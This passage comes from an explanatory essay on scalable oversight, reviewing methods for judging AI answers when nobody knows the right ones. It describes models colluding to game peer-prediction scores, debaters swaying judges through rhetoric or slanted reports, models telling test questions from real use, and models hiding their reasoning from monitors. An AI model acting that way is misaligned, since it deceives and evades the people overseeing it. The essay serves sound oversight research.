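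To prevent this, the version for language models asks the participants only for their answers, and a separate model makes the predictions. Qiu and colleagues call this model the expert, although it may know very little, so "predictor" is a clearer name. The predictor estimates how likely one participant, the target, is to give a particular answer, first without seeing another participant's answer and then after seeing it. The participant whose answer it saw, the source, gets the score

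log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

Suppose the predictor puts the chance that a second doctor will diagnose myopathy at 20%, and raises it to 60% when given the first doctor's diagnosis. If the second doctor does diagnose myopathy, the first doctor scores ln(0.6/0.2), or about 1.1. If the first doctor had lied and the predictor had lowered its estimate to 5%, the score would have been ln(0.05/0.2), or about −1.4. The first doctor's honest opinion is evidence about what another honest doctor will say, and a lie makes the prediction worse on average, so nobody can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. Qiu and colleagues use an existing proof that no other stable arrangement gives any participant a higher expected score.

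The proof assumes that the participants and the predictor start with the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. Qiu and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and prove a weaker result without it. If starting beliefs differ by a limited amount, and enough participants and predictors are drawn from the same population, lying can bring only a small expected gain.

In the main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, using a predictor with only 135 million parameters. The second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than rewarding answers that a judge with 7 billion parameters rated highly.

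Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones by the same model. Direct judging did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the size of the judge, but peer prediction still worked when the gap was more than a hundredfold. They suggest that a weak predictor can't work out the answer alone, so it relies more on the source and a lie harms its predictions more. The results varied across pairings of predictor and participant, with the honest version scoring higher on 44% to 81% of questions.

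A stronger predictor can make the method worse. The correlation between the method's scores and the correctness of answers was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter predictor but −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. A 7-billion-parameter judge that graded the answers directly reached 0.24. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing a predictor by testing candidates on a few questions with known answers, so in practice the method still needs some ground truth.

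Qiu and colleagues also found that the correlation between average scores and average accuracy across topics varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. They suspect that participants' starting beliefs differ less in scientific subjects. These results are discouraging for the use of peer prediction on moral questions.

Participants can also defeat the method by lying together, which the theorems don't rule out because they cover only a participant who lies alone. In one test with four participants, the scores favoured honesty when one of them was deceptive, but favoured deception when two or three were. The method worked better with a much smaller predictor.

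Even when everyone is honest, peer prediction rewards people for reporting what they believe, which may be false. The three models that share a misconception would earn good scores for repeating it, because each one's answer predicts the others'. A referee who is the only one to notice the gap on page 140 of a proof might score poorly for reporting it, because the report may not help anyone predict what the other referees will say. Qiu and colleagues suggest using a large and varied group, so that nobody can be sure they alone know something, but they aren't satisfied with this solution.

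### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Agreement among answerers contains no outside information about which answers are true. A little outside information can make a large difference, even if nobody can supply the full answer. For example, a cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but be sure that the problem isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such judgements, called complementary labels.

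Suppose each question has K options, and for each one a specialist rules out one option chosen at random from the K − 1 wrong ones. A model with accuracy A is wrong on a share 1 − A of the questions. When it is wrong, it has a 1 in K − 1 chance of having picked the option that the specialist ruled out. The rate at which it picks ruled-out options is therefore r = (1 − A)/(K − 1), which gives

A = 1 − (K − 1)r

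Yin and colleagues write the estimate as (K − 1)q − (K − 2), where q is the rate at which the model avoids the ruled-out option. Since q = 1 − r, this is the same as 1 − (K − 1)r. If a model picks the ruled-out option in 80 of 1,000 cases with four options each, r is 8% and the estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.08, or 76%.

An estimate from complementary labels is noisier than one from full answers. To match the precision of n full answers, a tester needs n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) complementary labels, where K is the number of options and A is the accuracy. At 76% accuracy, that is about 3.6 times as many labels with four options and 11.5 times as many with ten.

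The ruled-out option must be chosen at random. If specialists could choose it, they would tend to pick the most obviously wrong one. The model would probably avoid that option too, so its estimated accuracy would be too high. If it avoided every ruled-out option, the estimate would be 100%, however often it was wrong. Yin and colleagues prevent this by assigning one specialist to each option and picking a specialist at random for each question. That specialist says whether their option is correct. A "yes" gives the full answer, and a "no" gives a complementary label.

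The specialists supply evidence about the truth, so this method doesn't require models to make independent errors, but it does require the specialists to be right when they rule out an answer. That is often realistic in medicine, where a panel of specialists might assess a model's diagnoses even if none of them could make the diagnosis alone. It is much less realistic for a pension forecast, since no economist can say for certain which outcomes won't happen by 2056.

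### What contradictions prove

A tester can sometimes prove that a model made an error without outside information. If a model labels both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72" as true, even a tester who never learned arithmetic can tell that one of the answers is wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed such consistency checks to evaluate models that are more capable than their testers.

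Consistency checks work on forecasts long before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose a model puts the chance that a pension reform will raise income per head by 2056 at 60%, and the chance that it won't at 55%. Someone who believed both numbers would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the reform raises income, and 55 cents for one worth a dollar if it doesn't. They would spend $1.15 and get back exactly a dollar either way. At least one of the probabilities has to change, but the contradiction doesn't show which.

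Logical rules can also improve estimates based on agreement. In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2017), Platanios, Poon and colleagues studied classifiers whose answers had to follow logical rules, such as that nothing could belong to two categories at once. They treated agreement as a sign that the classifiers were right and a broken rule as proof that at least one was wrong. On four datasets, their estimates came within a few percent of the true accuracy. This result is encouraging for similar classifiers, but a shared mistake that breaks no rule would still look like a correct answer.

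Gorbett and colleagues extended consistency checks to pairs of models. They showed two models a claim and its opposite, separately, and counted how often both models accepted both claims. Each such case proves a shared error, because one of the claims must be false. For example, suppose two models judge 100 pairs of opposite claims and both accept the false claim in 10 pairs. If both also accept the true claim in 6 of those pairs, the tester can prove that the models share an error in at least 6% of pairs. In the other 4, at least one model rejects the true claim, so the tester can't prove a shared error. If both reject it, the tester can't distinguish their answers from correct ones.

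Gorbett and colleagues tested this method on 15 models. After they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, it exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted, depending on the data. When they instead read the verdicts from the models' internal activity, using classifiers trained on both claims in each pair, the range was 5% to 77%. A system that has learned to give consistent answers to opposite claims rarely contradicts itself, so this check misses almost all of its remaining errors. If developers rewarded consistency during training, a lack of contradictions would be very weak evidence of accuracy.

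For the same reason, passing a consistency check is weak evidence that moral advice is good. One adviser may give no weight to people living two centuries from now, and another may count them equally with people alive today. Both can be perfectly consistent, so the check can't help a government choose between them.

### Testing with a rubric instead of answers

de Wynter (2025), in *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators*, describes a way to test a model that labels data when nobody has any correct labels. The method, which de Wynter calls the No-Data Algorithm, borrows from cryptographic procedures in which one party proves that it knows something by answering random challenges.

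The tester needs a rubric, a list of yes/no criteria that determine the right label. In one experiment, the items were strings of zeros and ones, and the right label depended on whether a string met most of the criteria, such as having an even number of ones or having more than five ones. For each string, the model has to produce a label and a second string that meets the same criteria. A checker then picks one of two challenges at random. One tests whether parts of the two strings satisfy the criteria in the same way, and the other tests whether the full strings get the same results on the rubric. The model can't change its second string after the checker picks.

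de Wynter proves that a model without the relevant knowledge gets through r rounds with probability (1/4)ʳ, which is 1 in 64 for three rounds. The proof assumes that the rubric, together with a rule for combining its criteria, fully determines the correct label. A further result, about the accuracy of the final labels, assumes that the model bluffs whenever its label is wrong and never when it is right.

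In the experiments, the method was good at detecting when a model used the wrong rubric. GPT-4.1 judged chatbot answers in West Frisian, a language with very little labelled data. It passed the challenges for 86% to 88% of items when it had the right rubric and for less than 2% when it had the wrong one. With the right rubric, its labels matched those of native speakers about 76% of the time.

A high pass rate does not guarantee accurate labels. In the experiment with strings, a decision tree (a program that sorts items through a series of tests) passed every challenge on the kind of data it was trained on, yet only 62.2% of its labels were correct. It could produce convincing second strings without being good at labelling the first ones. De Wynter advises against taking a high pass rate to mean that a model is infallible.

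The algorithm needs no labelled examples, but it does need a rubric, which supplies much of the same information. To write one, somebody has to know what makes an answer correct and be able to put it into words. That is possible when, for example, a chatbot must reply in West Frisian without syntax errors. Fuzzy tasks have no agreed criteria, and de Wynter notes that when users supply their own rubric, the result shows only how far to trust the model by that rubric.

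## Can a judge who knows less reach the right verdict with AI help?

Measures of agreement use only the answers. A judge can also ask an AI system to defend its answer, or ask a second system to attack it. The foundation officer could never find a gap in a three-hundred-page proof, but might recognise one if an AI pointed to page 140 and explained what was wrong. Computer scientists have worked out how much a weak judge can learn this way under ideal conditions, and other researchers have tried it with people.

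### Random questions for a strong prover

Suppose an AI system claims that C is the product of A and B, two matrices (grids of numbers) with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns each. Redoing the work in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random column r of 1,000 zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes about three million. The two results always match if C is right and differ at least half the time if C is wrong anywhere, so a wrong product has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 such checks.

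An interactive proof extends this idea to a conversation. A weak checker asks a powerful prover questions, choosing some of them at random. A prover with a correct answer should be able to convince the checker, and one with a wrong answer should almost always fail, whatever it says.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, studied human checkers who make mistakes. In their example, an AI system claims that a conference schedule has no clashes, and the organiser checks randomly chosen requirements against the records. If one of J requirements fails, each check finds it with probability 1/J. The organiser accepts the schedule only after enough checks have passed to keep the risk of accepting a bad one below a chosen level.

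If a schedule has 500 requirements and a single clash, an organiser who checks requirements at random needs about 1,500 checks to cut the risk of missing the clash to 5%, so it would be better to read the whole list once. Each extra check also adds a chance of rejecting a good schedule by mistake. Over 1,500 checks, an organiser who wrongly fails one sound entry in a thousand would reject a perfect schedule more than three times in four.

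Random checks work well when a false claim has to be wrong in many places. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) use this in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* to check computations that rely on outside judgements, such as a person's opinion of a document. They require the computation to be robust, meaning that changing a small share of those judgements would not change the result. A false result must then rest on many false judgements, and a small sample will probably include one. In a test with an image classifier in place of a person, the checker typically needed about 76 judgements, even when the full computation used 67 million.

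Guan and colleagues also restore the AI to a saved state before each question, so it can't adjust its answer to fit earlier ones. Daniel got a similar benefit by questioning the two elders separately. The method fails if the AI can keep notes somewhere that the checker doesn't reset.

Many answers, including most proofs and programs, are not robust in this sense. If such an answer has a single hidden flaw, the checker needs someone to find it.

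### What the theory of debate promises

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that a second AI could help a less knowledgeable judge reach the right verdict. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and each tries to narrow the dispute to a point that the judge can settle.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that writes a large change to a program. A second AI says that one function gives the wrong result for a certain input. The first defends the function line by line. The second replies that one line calls a library that doesn't behave as claimed. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second answers that it describes a different version from the one in use. A person can now settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without understanding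 the rest of the program.

In theory, debate lets a weak judge settle very hard problems. A single prover can convince an efficient checker of any correct "yes" answer in NP by providing a certificate. With a debate of many rounds, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP. A typical PSPACE problem is whether the first player can force a win in a complicated board game. A written proof would need a reply to every possible sequence of moves, but a judge who knows only the rules can get the answer by watching two perfect players play one game.

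The theorem assumes that the debaters play perfectly. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) calls it "tempting" to conclude that people could supervise any model that solves PSPACE problems, and argues that research should focus on learning instead. Guan and colleagues object to another assumption, that one of the two debaters argues for the truth. People most need to supervise AI when they don't know whether they can trust any AI system.

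The theory also assumes a great deal about the judge. Zhang and colleagues point out that formal analyses of debate treat human judgements as the definition of what is correct. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee the right verdict if the judge misreads the version number. On what a government owes to people two centuries from now, a perfect debate would reveal only what follows from the judge's own smaller moral judgements.

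### When nobody can find the flaw

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument whose fatal error is very hard to find, which they called the problem of obfuscated arguments.

Suppose a debater defends a false conclusion with 1,000 plausible steps. Both debaters know that one step is wrong, but neither knows which. If the opponent challenges a step at random, that step has a 99.9% chance of being sound, and the judge will see the challenge fail. The judge can't reject all such arguments, because a correct argument of the same length would look the same.

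One solution is to make debaters write out every step in a form people can check. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the written-out argument can be too long for an AI to produce, even if the AI's own reasoning was short.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead changed the opponent's task. One AI, the prover, divides its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a claim and show that its probability is too high or too low. The estimator doesn't need to find the flaw. If it gives each of 1,000 independent claims a 99.9% chance of being true, its estimates imply only a 37% chance that all of them are true. A prover who can't tell the true claims from the false one can't show that any of these probabilities is wrong.

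This procedure also rejects some correct arguments. An honest prover can be sure of winning only with a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion changes little when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. The first version of the main theorem's proof contained an error because the definition of stability was wrong. Three of its authors later corrected the error.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler procedure for the same class of problems. Suppose an AI says that a conclusion is true because two-thirds of the papers in a field are sound and support it, and everyone agrees that a majority would be enough. If the conclusion is false, at most half the papers are sound and support it, so the AI must have misdescribed at least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 of all the papers, which is a quarter of those it cited. An opponent who picks one of the cited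 papers at random has at least a 25% chance of exposing the false claim, and ten picks raise this to at least 94%.

If the AI instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the conclusion, one false claim could reverse the majority, and the opponent might have to check all 50 to find it. Li and colleagues therefore let the opponent win by showing that the argument is too fragile. They regard this restriction as natural when each part of the argument rests on a fuzzy human judgement.

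Random checking saves even more work when the smaller claims depend on further claims. If there are three levels like this one, with 99 claims under each claim, a full check would cover almost a million claims at the bottom. Checking one random path catches a false conclusion with probability (1/4)³, or 1 in 64, so checking about 190 paths catches it 95% of the time. Li and colleagues prove that no procedure can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box.

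This method suits conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence, as a good pension forecast might, if somebody can judge each piece. It doesn't help with an ordinary proof, because every step is necessary and one error invalidates the proof.

### Accepting answers that survive criticism

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, use a similar idea to compare models without an answer key. They call the method critique-resilient benchmarking. It works as follows:

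1. One model writes a question and answers it.
2. Every other model looks for faults in the question and in that answer. The testers drop the question if any objection holds up.
3. A second model answers the question.
4. The model that wrote the question either accepts the new answer or attacks it with a witness, such as a counterexample or a step that doesn't follow.
5. The two models can argue about the witness for up to five turns each. The uninvolved models then vote on whether it is valid, and people decide if the vote isn't unanimous.

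The human judges rule only on the disputed point, so they don't have to confirm the whole answer. A critic can also win by showing that an answer leaves out too much for anyone to check it in a reasonable time, so models have a reason to write answers that people can follow.

The results go into a formula for the chance that model b gives an acceptable answer to a question by model a:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(β − α − δ))

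Here β is b's strength at answering, α is a's strength at writing hard questions, and δ is how much harder this question is than a's others. If β exceeds α + δ by 2, the chance is 88%.

Marro and colleagues considered scoring critics separately but found that the data could not support it. An answer may survive criticism because the question was easy or because the critic missed a real error, and the outcome is the same in both cases.

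For the same reason, an answer can survive criticism without being correct. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are correct, and critics never succeed against those. The share of surviving answers that are correct then depends only on the critics' detection rate. If they find witnesses against 70% of the wrong answers, 86 answers survive and 93% of them are correct. If they find witnesses against only 20%, 96 answers survive and 83% are correct.

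The method also requires errors to have witnesses, meaning specific evidence that proves the error. Marro and colleagues say this requirement fails for subjective evaluation and for some claims that something exists when nobody has constructed an example. They leave open whether the method could work for ethics, creative writing or policy analysis. In a pension forecast, a critic could prove an arithmetic error but not a wrong assumption about birth rates in 2056.

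The method was tested on mathematics with eight models, from the old GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 areas, for a total of 352 questions, and the models made 2,464 attempts to answer them. People with advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science spent about 90 hours on the disputes.

The resulting rankings had correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 (1 would mean the same order) with the models' rankings on three mathematics competitions. This is encouraging, but even an imprecise method could place GPT-3.5 below GPT-5.2. More surprisingly, the rankings hardly changed when weak models replaced the human adjudicators. Even GPT-3.5, by far the worst at answering the questions, usually agreed with the humans about whether an objection was valid.

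Some wrong answers survived. Marro and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5.4, to compare pairs of surviving answers to the same question, and it classified 160 of 3,779 pairs as contradictory. At least one answer in each contradictory pair must be wrong. The contradiction rate was 14% to 18% for pairs that included GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs of the strongest models. Strong models may make fewer errors that survive, but they may also make the same errors as each other, which this comparison can't detect.

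### Checking or just deferring?

The adjudicators in that study were specialists. A more worrying case is someone who has to judge an AI's answer in a field they don't know.

In a promising early experiment in 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues asked people to answer difficult questions while talking to a chatbot. These participants did better than the chatbot alone or people without it, and they reported using strategies such as cross-examining the model.

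*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the conversations. On one of the two sets of questions, a test of factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. They did best when they sent none. The longer conversations may simply reflect harder questions, but Recchia and colleagues suggest that people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

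A person who defers to the model only on questions they can't answer can outscore both the model and themselves working alone, without catching any of the model's errors. Suppose the person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, for a score of 55%. The model scores 70% overall, and also 70% on the questions the person doesn't know. Together they score 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7, or 82%. But on the questions the person doesn't know, the pair does no better than the model alone.

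Deference can't explain all of the 2022 result. The other set of questions covered long stories that people didn't have time to finish, so they could seldom have known the answers already. Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy on those questions.

Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 106 British freelancers and 48 questions about surgery, contract law, evidence law and the constructed language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers. Participants saw an answer from GPT-4 and learned that its answers were usually, but not always, correct. They then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also got a list of suggested research questions from GPT-4.

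GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants were right 74% of the time without the suggestions and 73% with them, so they would have done about as well by accepting every answer.

Participants' research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers, so the research helped somewhat. Many participants treated a failure to find contrary evidence as support. One reported finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer" and concluded that the AI was right. But the searches could easily miss an error. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought that only 39% of the research questions it suggested were likely to lead a layperson towards the correct answer.

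Seeing arguments for both sides did not clearly solve the problem. In a preliminary experiment with 192 people and an older model, people who talked to the model scored 69%, people who also read one short argument for each answer scored 73%, and the model alone scored 75%. This was a very limited form of debate, since neither side could reply.

### Debates that change people's minds

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested longer debates as part of a study with 507 people. The questions covered ten topics in science and technology that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three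 turns of up to 100 words. About half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic.

Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another group questioned a single AI that defended an assigned statement, which was true in some sessions and false in others. With this method, called consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate helps people correct false beliefs. The improvement is evidence for this, but the final accuracy was not much better than tossing a coin. The debate group also started with lower accuracy, so it had more room to improve. Judging from the percentages, the groups had around 90 and 80 people, too few to show that 57.6% is reliably better than 48.8%.

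When several people voted after reading a debate, and the more confident votes counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. In a pooled sample, people were right 61.3% of the time after the debate, but 75.0% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, which they did in only about a quarter of judgements. Discussing the debate with other people produced no further improvement.

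The same debates helped AI judges much less. The table shows accuracy before and after a debate when nobody had told the models what to believe.

| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | 72.3% | 47.5% |

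Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Most of these models already had the relevant knowledge, so a debate could add little. Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to start with particular beliefs, half of them false. Debate then significantly helped GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro but still did not help Claude Sonnet 4.

In three-judge panels made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who was alone in its belief was also more likely to give it up when it was correct (25.8% of the time) than when it was false (17.7%). Seven-judge panels with a mix of models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% after discussion, which is one reason not to fill a panel with copies.

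### Winning without better evidence

Debate is supposed to reward the debater with the better case. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether style alone could change the verdict. Two AI systems debated who had committed the crime in a detective story, one accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Both had to stick to the facts of the story. Each of 369 participants read one debate and chose a suspect.

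In most debates, Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's arguments to be longer, use more jargon, contain logical fallacies, or make the reader fixate on an early piece of information. They did this equally often for the side accusing the culprit and the side accusing the innocent suspect, to separate the effect of the style from the effect of being right.

The rewriting moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). A side that would otherwise win half its debates would therefore win about 59% with the rewriting. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own, because few people saw each one.

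The average probably overstates the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges. But they did not train the debaters to win, and training with a human judge's verdicts could lead models to find techniques that work better than these four. Participants who correctly identified the altered side chose it less often than others did (48% compared with 63%), though only 30% identified it.

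People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The difference may not be due to speaking order, because there were only four stories and the order never changed within a story. The two stories in which the side accusing the real culprit spoke first may have been easier.

Debaters could also influence a judge without causing a wrong verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows mathematically that a debater can slightly bias its reports to convey information about something else and still win. For example, a judge might reach the right conclusion about a pension reform but form a slanted view of the party that proposed it.

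### Why the results differ

Recchia's participants could have scored 75% by always trusting the AI. Someone who always trusted a consultant with a randomly assigned side would score only 50%. Debate can therefore beat that kind of consultancy much more easily than it can beat trust in a model that is usually right. In 2026 Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which people using such a method had done better than people who just saw a leading model's answer. The study by Carro and colleagues is not such a test, because their consultants argued for assigned statements. Claude Sonnet 4 got about 85% of their questions right without any debate, far more than the people who read a debate.

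Debate is meant to help when nobody knows whether the model deserves trust, so that comparison doesn't make it pointless. But the comparison does suggest a higher standard for success. A method for checking important answers should make judges right nearly all the time, and a statistically significant improvement may fall far short of that.

The amount of new information in a debate also seems to matter. According to Carro and colleagues, earlier experiments found clear benefits when debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see, but less consistent benefits when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Carro's human judges learned facts about unfamiliar technology, while most of the AI judges already knew them. In the detective debates, both sides argued from the same small set of facts, so the outcome could depend more on presentation. Liu and colleagues found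 that people who explained their choice by citing physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This doesn't show that telling judges to look for physical evidence would help, but that would be easy to test.

A judge can also reach the correct verdict without finding the real error. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) note in *FindTheFlaws* that most experiments record only whether the judge accepted or rejected an answer. A judge who rejects a faulty program because of a line that is actually correct would be counted as successful, but might accept the next faulty program. The *FindTheFlaws* collection of flawed solutions includes experts' descriptions of the errors, so researchers can check whether judges found them.

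All of these experiments used questions with known answers, because the researchers needed them to score the judges. Applying the results to questions without known answers is therefore an inference. A debater arguing that supersonic airliners existed can name flights that took place, but one with the correct forecast for 2056 has no such fact to cite and may not know that the forecast is correct.

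## Does success on checkable questions carry over to uncheckable ones?

A hospital wants an AI system's opinion on undiagnosed patients. It first tests the system on patients with confirmed diagnoses, and if the system does well, the hospital trusts it with the undiagnosed ones. Developers, governments and foundation officers reason the same way when a system's record on questions they can check leads them to trust it on questions they can't.

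A tester can use statistics to generalize from a sample of checkable questions to other questions of the same kind. Generalizing to questions that nobody can check requires the further assumption that whatever made the system right on the checkable questions still applies to the uncheckable ones.

### What 285 right answers out of 300 establish

Suppose a tester puts 300 seed questions to a system and it gets 285 right, or 95%. The usual 95% margin of error is

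1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 300) ≈ 0.025

so the system's accuracy on questions of this kind is probably between 92.5% and 97.5%. Ten thousand seed questions would shrink the margin from 2.5 points to about 0.4.

The calculation assumes that the seeds are a random sample of the questions people will ask. If 40% of the real questions are of a different kind, the test doesn't measure accuracy on those, and accuracy over the whole workload could be anywhere from 57% (0.6 × 95%) to 97%. More seeds of the same kind would hardly narrow that range. Cooke's method of weighting human experts depends on the same assumption, usually with only about ten seed questions.

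The system must also be unable to tell seeds from real questions. Suppose it recognises 80% of the seeds as tests and gets 99% of those right, but gets only 79% right when it takes a question for ordinary use. It will score 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 79% = 95% on the seeds, while only 79% of the answers its users get will be right. This is a realistic worry, since Gemini 2.5 Pro could already distinguish records of evaluations from records of real use fairly well. Questions that resemble the training data can also mislead a tester. The diagnostic system, for example, did far better on diseases from its training data than on others.

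Finally, the answer key has to be right. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. The reference answers to 16 of them were incorrect or physically impossible. A system that never made a mistake would score about 84% on a test like that. Harder seeds are more like the questions people really want answered, but it is also harder to be sure their answer keys are right.

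### Tests that no person could sit

A human expert will answer a few dozen seed questions before losing patience, and will remember a question if the tester asks it again. A tester can give a language model thousands of questions, and put each one to a fresh copy with no memory of earlier answers.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests models on questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. It has 136 original questions, each with three variants that change names, reorder clauses or alter the layout without changing the task. Eighteen models each answered all 544 questions six times, giving 58,752 answers. From these, the paper estimates how often a model would get all four versions of a question right on four tries each, which takes sixteen correct answers in a row.

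| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all sixteen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Some of this drop occurs because small error rates add up over sixteen tries. If each of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers had an independent 2.2% chance of being wrong, it would get all sixteen right only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It does much better than that because its mistakes are concentrated on the same few questions.

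That is good for most users, but it makes errors harder to find without an answer key. A tester can compare answers from fresh copies of a model, but this won't reveal an error that every copy makes. Averaged over the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times.

The variants give better evidence about transfer. Failing one variant of an easy question only weakly predicted failing the others, so a model that answered three correctly could still fail the fourth. Gemini 4 Carbon got all sixteen right 80.5% of the time, close to the 77.4% expected if its failures on the four variants had been unrelated. In one set of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models got that variant wrong in 78 of 108 tries, and the other three combined in 11 of 324.

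The hardest broad categories also differed between people and models. People did worst on mathematical and rule-following questions and best on visual ones, and models did the reverse. We expect a person who can solve research problems in mathematics to be able to count keys on a ring, because people learn to count first. A tester who expects the same of a model will misjudge which questions are "like" the seeds.

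These error rates do not describe ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. Also, 73% of the wrong answers were failures of visual perception, which have little to do with questions about pension reform. The people in the study were not perfectly reliable either. They answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, a lower share than most of the models, and they could not have answered the same question six times without remembering their earlier answers.

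A tester can also withhold information. If a model gives a pension forecast with the same confidence after the tester deletes the birth-rate figures, the forecast probably didn't depend on them. This test doesn't work on an economist who has already seen the figures. In about 8% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, the model accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle instead of the altered one. A tester can expose such answers by removing or altering the crucial fact, even without knowing the right answer.

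The most ambitious test would use a model trained only on text from before some date. The training text could cover the luminiferous aether and the 1887 experiment that cast doubt on it, but not Einstein's 1905 theory, and the tester could see whether the model produces a similar theory. This would test the model on a question that was still open when its training text was written, but whose answer the tester has. The same approach could produce thirty-year forecasts that a tester can score today. A model whose training text ends in 1990 could forecast the effects of every pension reform of that year, which is more than a human forecaster could do in a lifetime.

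It would be hard to do well. Later knowledge can leak in through modern editions and misdated documents. There is much less old text than new, so the model would be weaker than current ones, and its failure would be weak evidence about them. The forecasts would also all cover the same thirty years, so a single surprise, such as a financial crisis, could make many of them wrong at once. Even if the model succeeded, it would have been tested only on discoveries that people later confirmed.

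### Looking at how the answer came about

If two students score 95% on a test, a teacher who reads their working will trust the one who used a general method more than the one who memorised past papers. Language models often write out their reasoning before answering, and a tester can read it for the same purpose. If the reasoning uses a method that would also apply to an uncheckable question, that is evidence of transfer that a score can't provide.

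The evidence from models' visible reasoning is getting weaker. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute thinks other methods can't yet fully replace monitoring this reasoning.

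*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* finds that the model probably has a time horizon of 15 to 40 minutes when it doesn't write out any reasoning. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. The UK institute's estimate for mathematics alone is 30 minutes. The figure is rough because the model solved nearly all the tasks. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028. A person can work through a good deal of philosophical argument in half an hour.

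Researchers can also measure a model's internal activity, for example by training a classifier to recognise the pattern that goes with true statements. Such measurements sometimes contain information that the model's answers leave out. But researchers have to train the classifier on statements they can check, so its accuracy, like the model's, may not carry over to statements they can't. It may still fail on different questions than the model does, which would make it useful as a second opinion.

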